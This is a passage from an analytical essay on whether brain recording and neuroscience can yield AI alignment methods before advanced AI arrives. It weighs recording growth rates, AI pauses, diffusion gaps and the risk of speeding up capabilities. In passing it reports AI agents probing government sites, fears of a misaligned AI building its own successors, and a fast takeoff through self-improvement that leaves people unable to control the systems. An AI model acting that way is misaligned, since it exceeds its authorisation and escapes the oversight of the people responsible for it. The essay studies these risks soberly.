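of its original duration. Suppose a five-year project spends two years on analysis, so p = 0.4. With analysis ten times as fast, it takes 0.64 of the original time, or 3.2 years. Even instant analysis leaves three years of surgery, training animals and recording from them. AI may also help to design better probes and microscopes, but someone would still have to build them and test them in living tissue. And the AI systems that could speed up neuroscience most will be the most advanced ones, which arrive at about the time the research is supposed to be finished.

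The other way to gain time is to slow AI down. OpenAI did so more than once in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused one type of training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had stopped training its newest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

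Pauses this short make almost no difference to neural recording. If electrodes record 3,000 neurons and that number doubles every 5.2 years, it grows by about 15 in two weeks. A one-year pause would add 14 percent to electrode counts and 54 percent to imaging counts. A pause would have to last more than five years for electrode counts to double.

A pause at one company may not delay the frontier, because its competitors can keep going. Globaia lists a top capability score of 174 in November 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In August, the AI Futures Project used 161 as the current score on Epoch AI's index. If the two figures are on the same scale, the leading score rose 13 points in about three months, almost as much as it had previously been rising per year.

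A longer, coordinated halt would matter more. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. The workshop also listed slowing AI as one way to give neurotechnology more time, but noted that this would require cooperation against the participants' own financial interests. Any such delay would be added to the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no deliberate slowdown. Progress could also slow without a pause, and Astral Codex Ten mentions a worldwide shortage of computing power from around 2028 as one possible cause.

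### Whether late findings are useless

To meet a deadline, researchers have to record the neurons, analyse the data, turn what they learn into a method and test it on AI systems. These later steps can take years. For example, the first recording of a million mouse neurons appeared in 2021, and a detailed account of how many independent patterns such recordings contain, by some of the same researchers, followed in 2024. That account described mouse brain activity and did not apply the findings to AI.

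If a three-year delay is typical, recordings would have to exist by early 2030 to yield a method by the Metaculus date, or by about 2047 for AI in 2050. For AI at the end of 2027, they would have had to exist by the end of 2024. On the earliest forecasts, then, only existing data can help, however fast neural recording grows. The delay strengthens the argument that recording will come too late, and three years may be optimistic for work that has to go from a brain to a tested alignment method.

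The third premise, that findings lose all their value once advanced AI exists, is a stronger claim. It would be true if people lost control of AI within months of the first advanced system. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if AI systems can keep improving their own software without more hardware. They fear that a company will use a misaligned AI to research and build its successors. Neuroscientists could do very little in a year, even with excellent analysis software, because many of their experiments take longer than that.

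A slower transition would leave time to use late findings. An Astral Codex Ten post defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. Companies need time to adopt the technology, and regulation may delay them. The post gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it's under ten. In ten years, electrode counts would grow 3.8-fold at the rate since 1990, and imaging counts about 76-fold, enough to cover a mouse brain.

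But the diffusion gap probably overstates the time available for alignment. An AI company can use a new model for its own research long before accountants and lawyers elsewhere adopt it, and the risk that worries Lifland and colleagues begins inside the company. The time available for alignment lasts only as long as people can still inspect, retrain or replace the systems they have built. Nobody has a good estimate of how long that is, and it could be much shorter than the time offices take to adopt AI.

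Late findings would be especially valuable after a successful pause. Suppose governments agreed to stop development shortly after the first superhuman AI researcher appeared. The world would then have several years to work out how to make advanced AI safe, and a better understanding of human motives might be one of the things it needed. In that case, the third premise would be false even though advanced AI had arrived early.

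The argument also treats "in time" as a yes-or-no question, although nobody knows the deadline. Astral Codex Ten's estimates give a method ready in 2034 about an even chance of coming before AGI, and one ready in 2045 a one-in-four chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures give a method ready in 2050 about a 60 percent chance. A funder who multiplies these chances by the method's value could reasonably support a slow project, provided that success would help a great deal and no faster project offered more. Delay lowers the expected value of brain recording, but concluding that the value is zero requires near certainty that AI will come early and that the transition will be fast.

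### Where people stand

The workshop participants accepted much of the argument but not its conclusion. They agreed that the longer a technology takes to develop compared with AGI, the less likely it is to contribute much, and Thiergart and Norman call this a major risk for the whole field. They also wrote that even unlikely approaches were worth exploring because highly effective alignment strategies were scarce. But they wanted a closer look at the costs and technical obstacles before anyone moved substantial resources from other alignment work into neurotechnology.

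Sumner Norman, one of the two authors, conceded in a separate comment that electrode-based interfaces don't scale and that the next generation may come too late, depending on when AGI arrives. He thought they were probably worth developing anyway because the work mostly draws on different money and expertise than alignment research does. Engineers who build ultrasound devices wouldn't otherwise be studying language models, nor would medical investors be funding alignment research.

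If that's right, even a small chance of success may justify the work, because alignment loses little if it fails. But the reply doesn't show that the findings will come in time. The reply is also weaker for donors who have set money aside for AI safety, since what they spend on brain recording can't go to other safety research. Private investors may not share alignment researchers' goals. Thiergart and Norman note that emulation could attract commercial money for health care, entertainment or longer life, but that such funders might ignore questions that matter for alignment, such as whether to keep the technology secret.

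Mineault and colleagues mainly disagree with the first premise. They share the doubts about measuring every cell in a mammalian brain, but most of the proposals they examine don't require it. They also see value in ideas that neuroscience might inspire, which don't require engineers to feed recordings into an AI system. This is a reasonable answer to the argument as stated, but it is less reassuring about alignment, because their best-tested proposals concern perception.

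Other sceptics think that brain research is becoming irrelevant to AI, however fast it goes. One commenter on *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a post about a group of scientists who want AI to learn more from neuroscience, argued that people have long believed AI needs some new ingredient, often one from neuroscience, and that this belief has been losing ground. The commenter also thought that existing insights from neuroscience were becoming steadily less important to AI. Another participant pointed out in reply that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Terry Sejnowski and other prominent researchers had endorsed the opposite position.

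The list of names shows that experts disagree, but it doesn't address the observation about the trend. A better reply is that past insights came from much smaller recordings than those now possible. The sceptical commenter partly agreed, saying that more detailed measurements might become feasible over the coming decades and lead to insights of a different kind. If advanced AI arrives sooner than that, those insights would come too late.

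This scepticism is also about how to build capable AI, which is a different question from how to align it. Engineers may never need to know how the brain produces compassion to build an AI system that programs better, but they might need to know it to build one that cares about people. However, if the most capable systems are built very differently from the brain, transferring a mechanism from one to the other will be harder. For example, a circuit that steers learning in a mouse may have no obvious place in a large language model.

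### The risk of speeding up AI

Brain research could also make the deadline come sooner. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns so much from so little experience, AI companies would want to use the discovery, and many supporters of NeuroAI hope they will. Emulation projects carry the same risk, because a team might understand the brain's learning methods well enough to build a powerful AI system years before it could emulate a particular brain.

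Thiergart and Norman suggest that a technology that advances AI capabilities more than alignment should perhaps not count as an alignment approach. Researchers could try to keep dangerous findings secret, but that makes development harder. Secrecy may also fail, because other companies could be working on the same technology and funders may expect access to the results.

The slow growth of recording limits this danger as well as the benefits. If AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a discovery that depends on much larger recordings will come too late to align it or to hasten it. Both effects matter more if AI arrives in the 2030s or later. The same discovery could then speed up AI before it makes AI safer, because a company can adopt a learning method as soon as it improves test scores, but an alignment method has to work in situations that nobody has tested.

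Experiments so far give little sign that training on brain recordings makes AI more capable. When Gokce and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network further on brain recordings, it became slightly worse at labelling images. The risk of advancing AI capabilities also depends on which part of the brain researchers study. A general account of learning in the cortex would help anyone building more capable AI. Knowing how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce compassion would probably add much less to an AI system's abilities, and it is more directly relevant to the system's goals.
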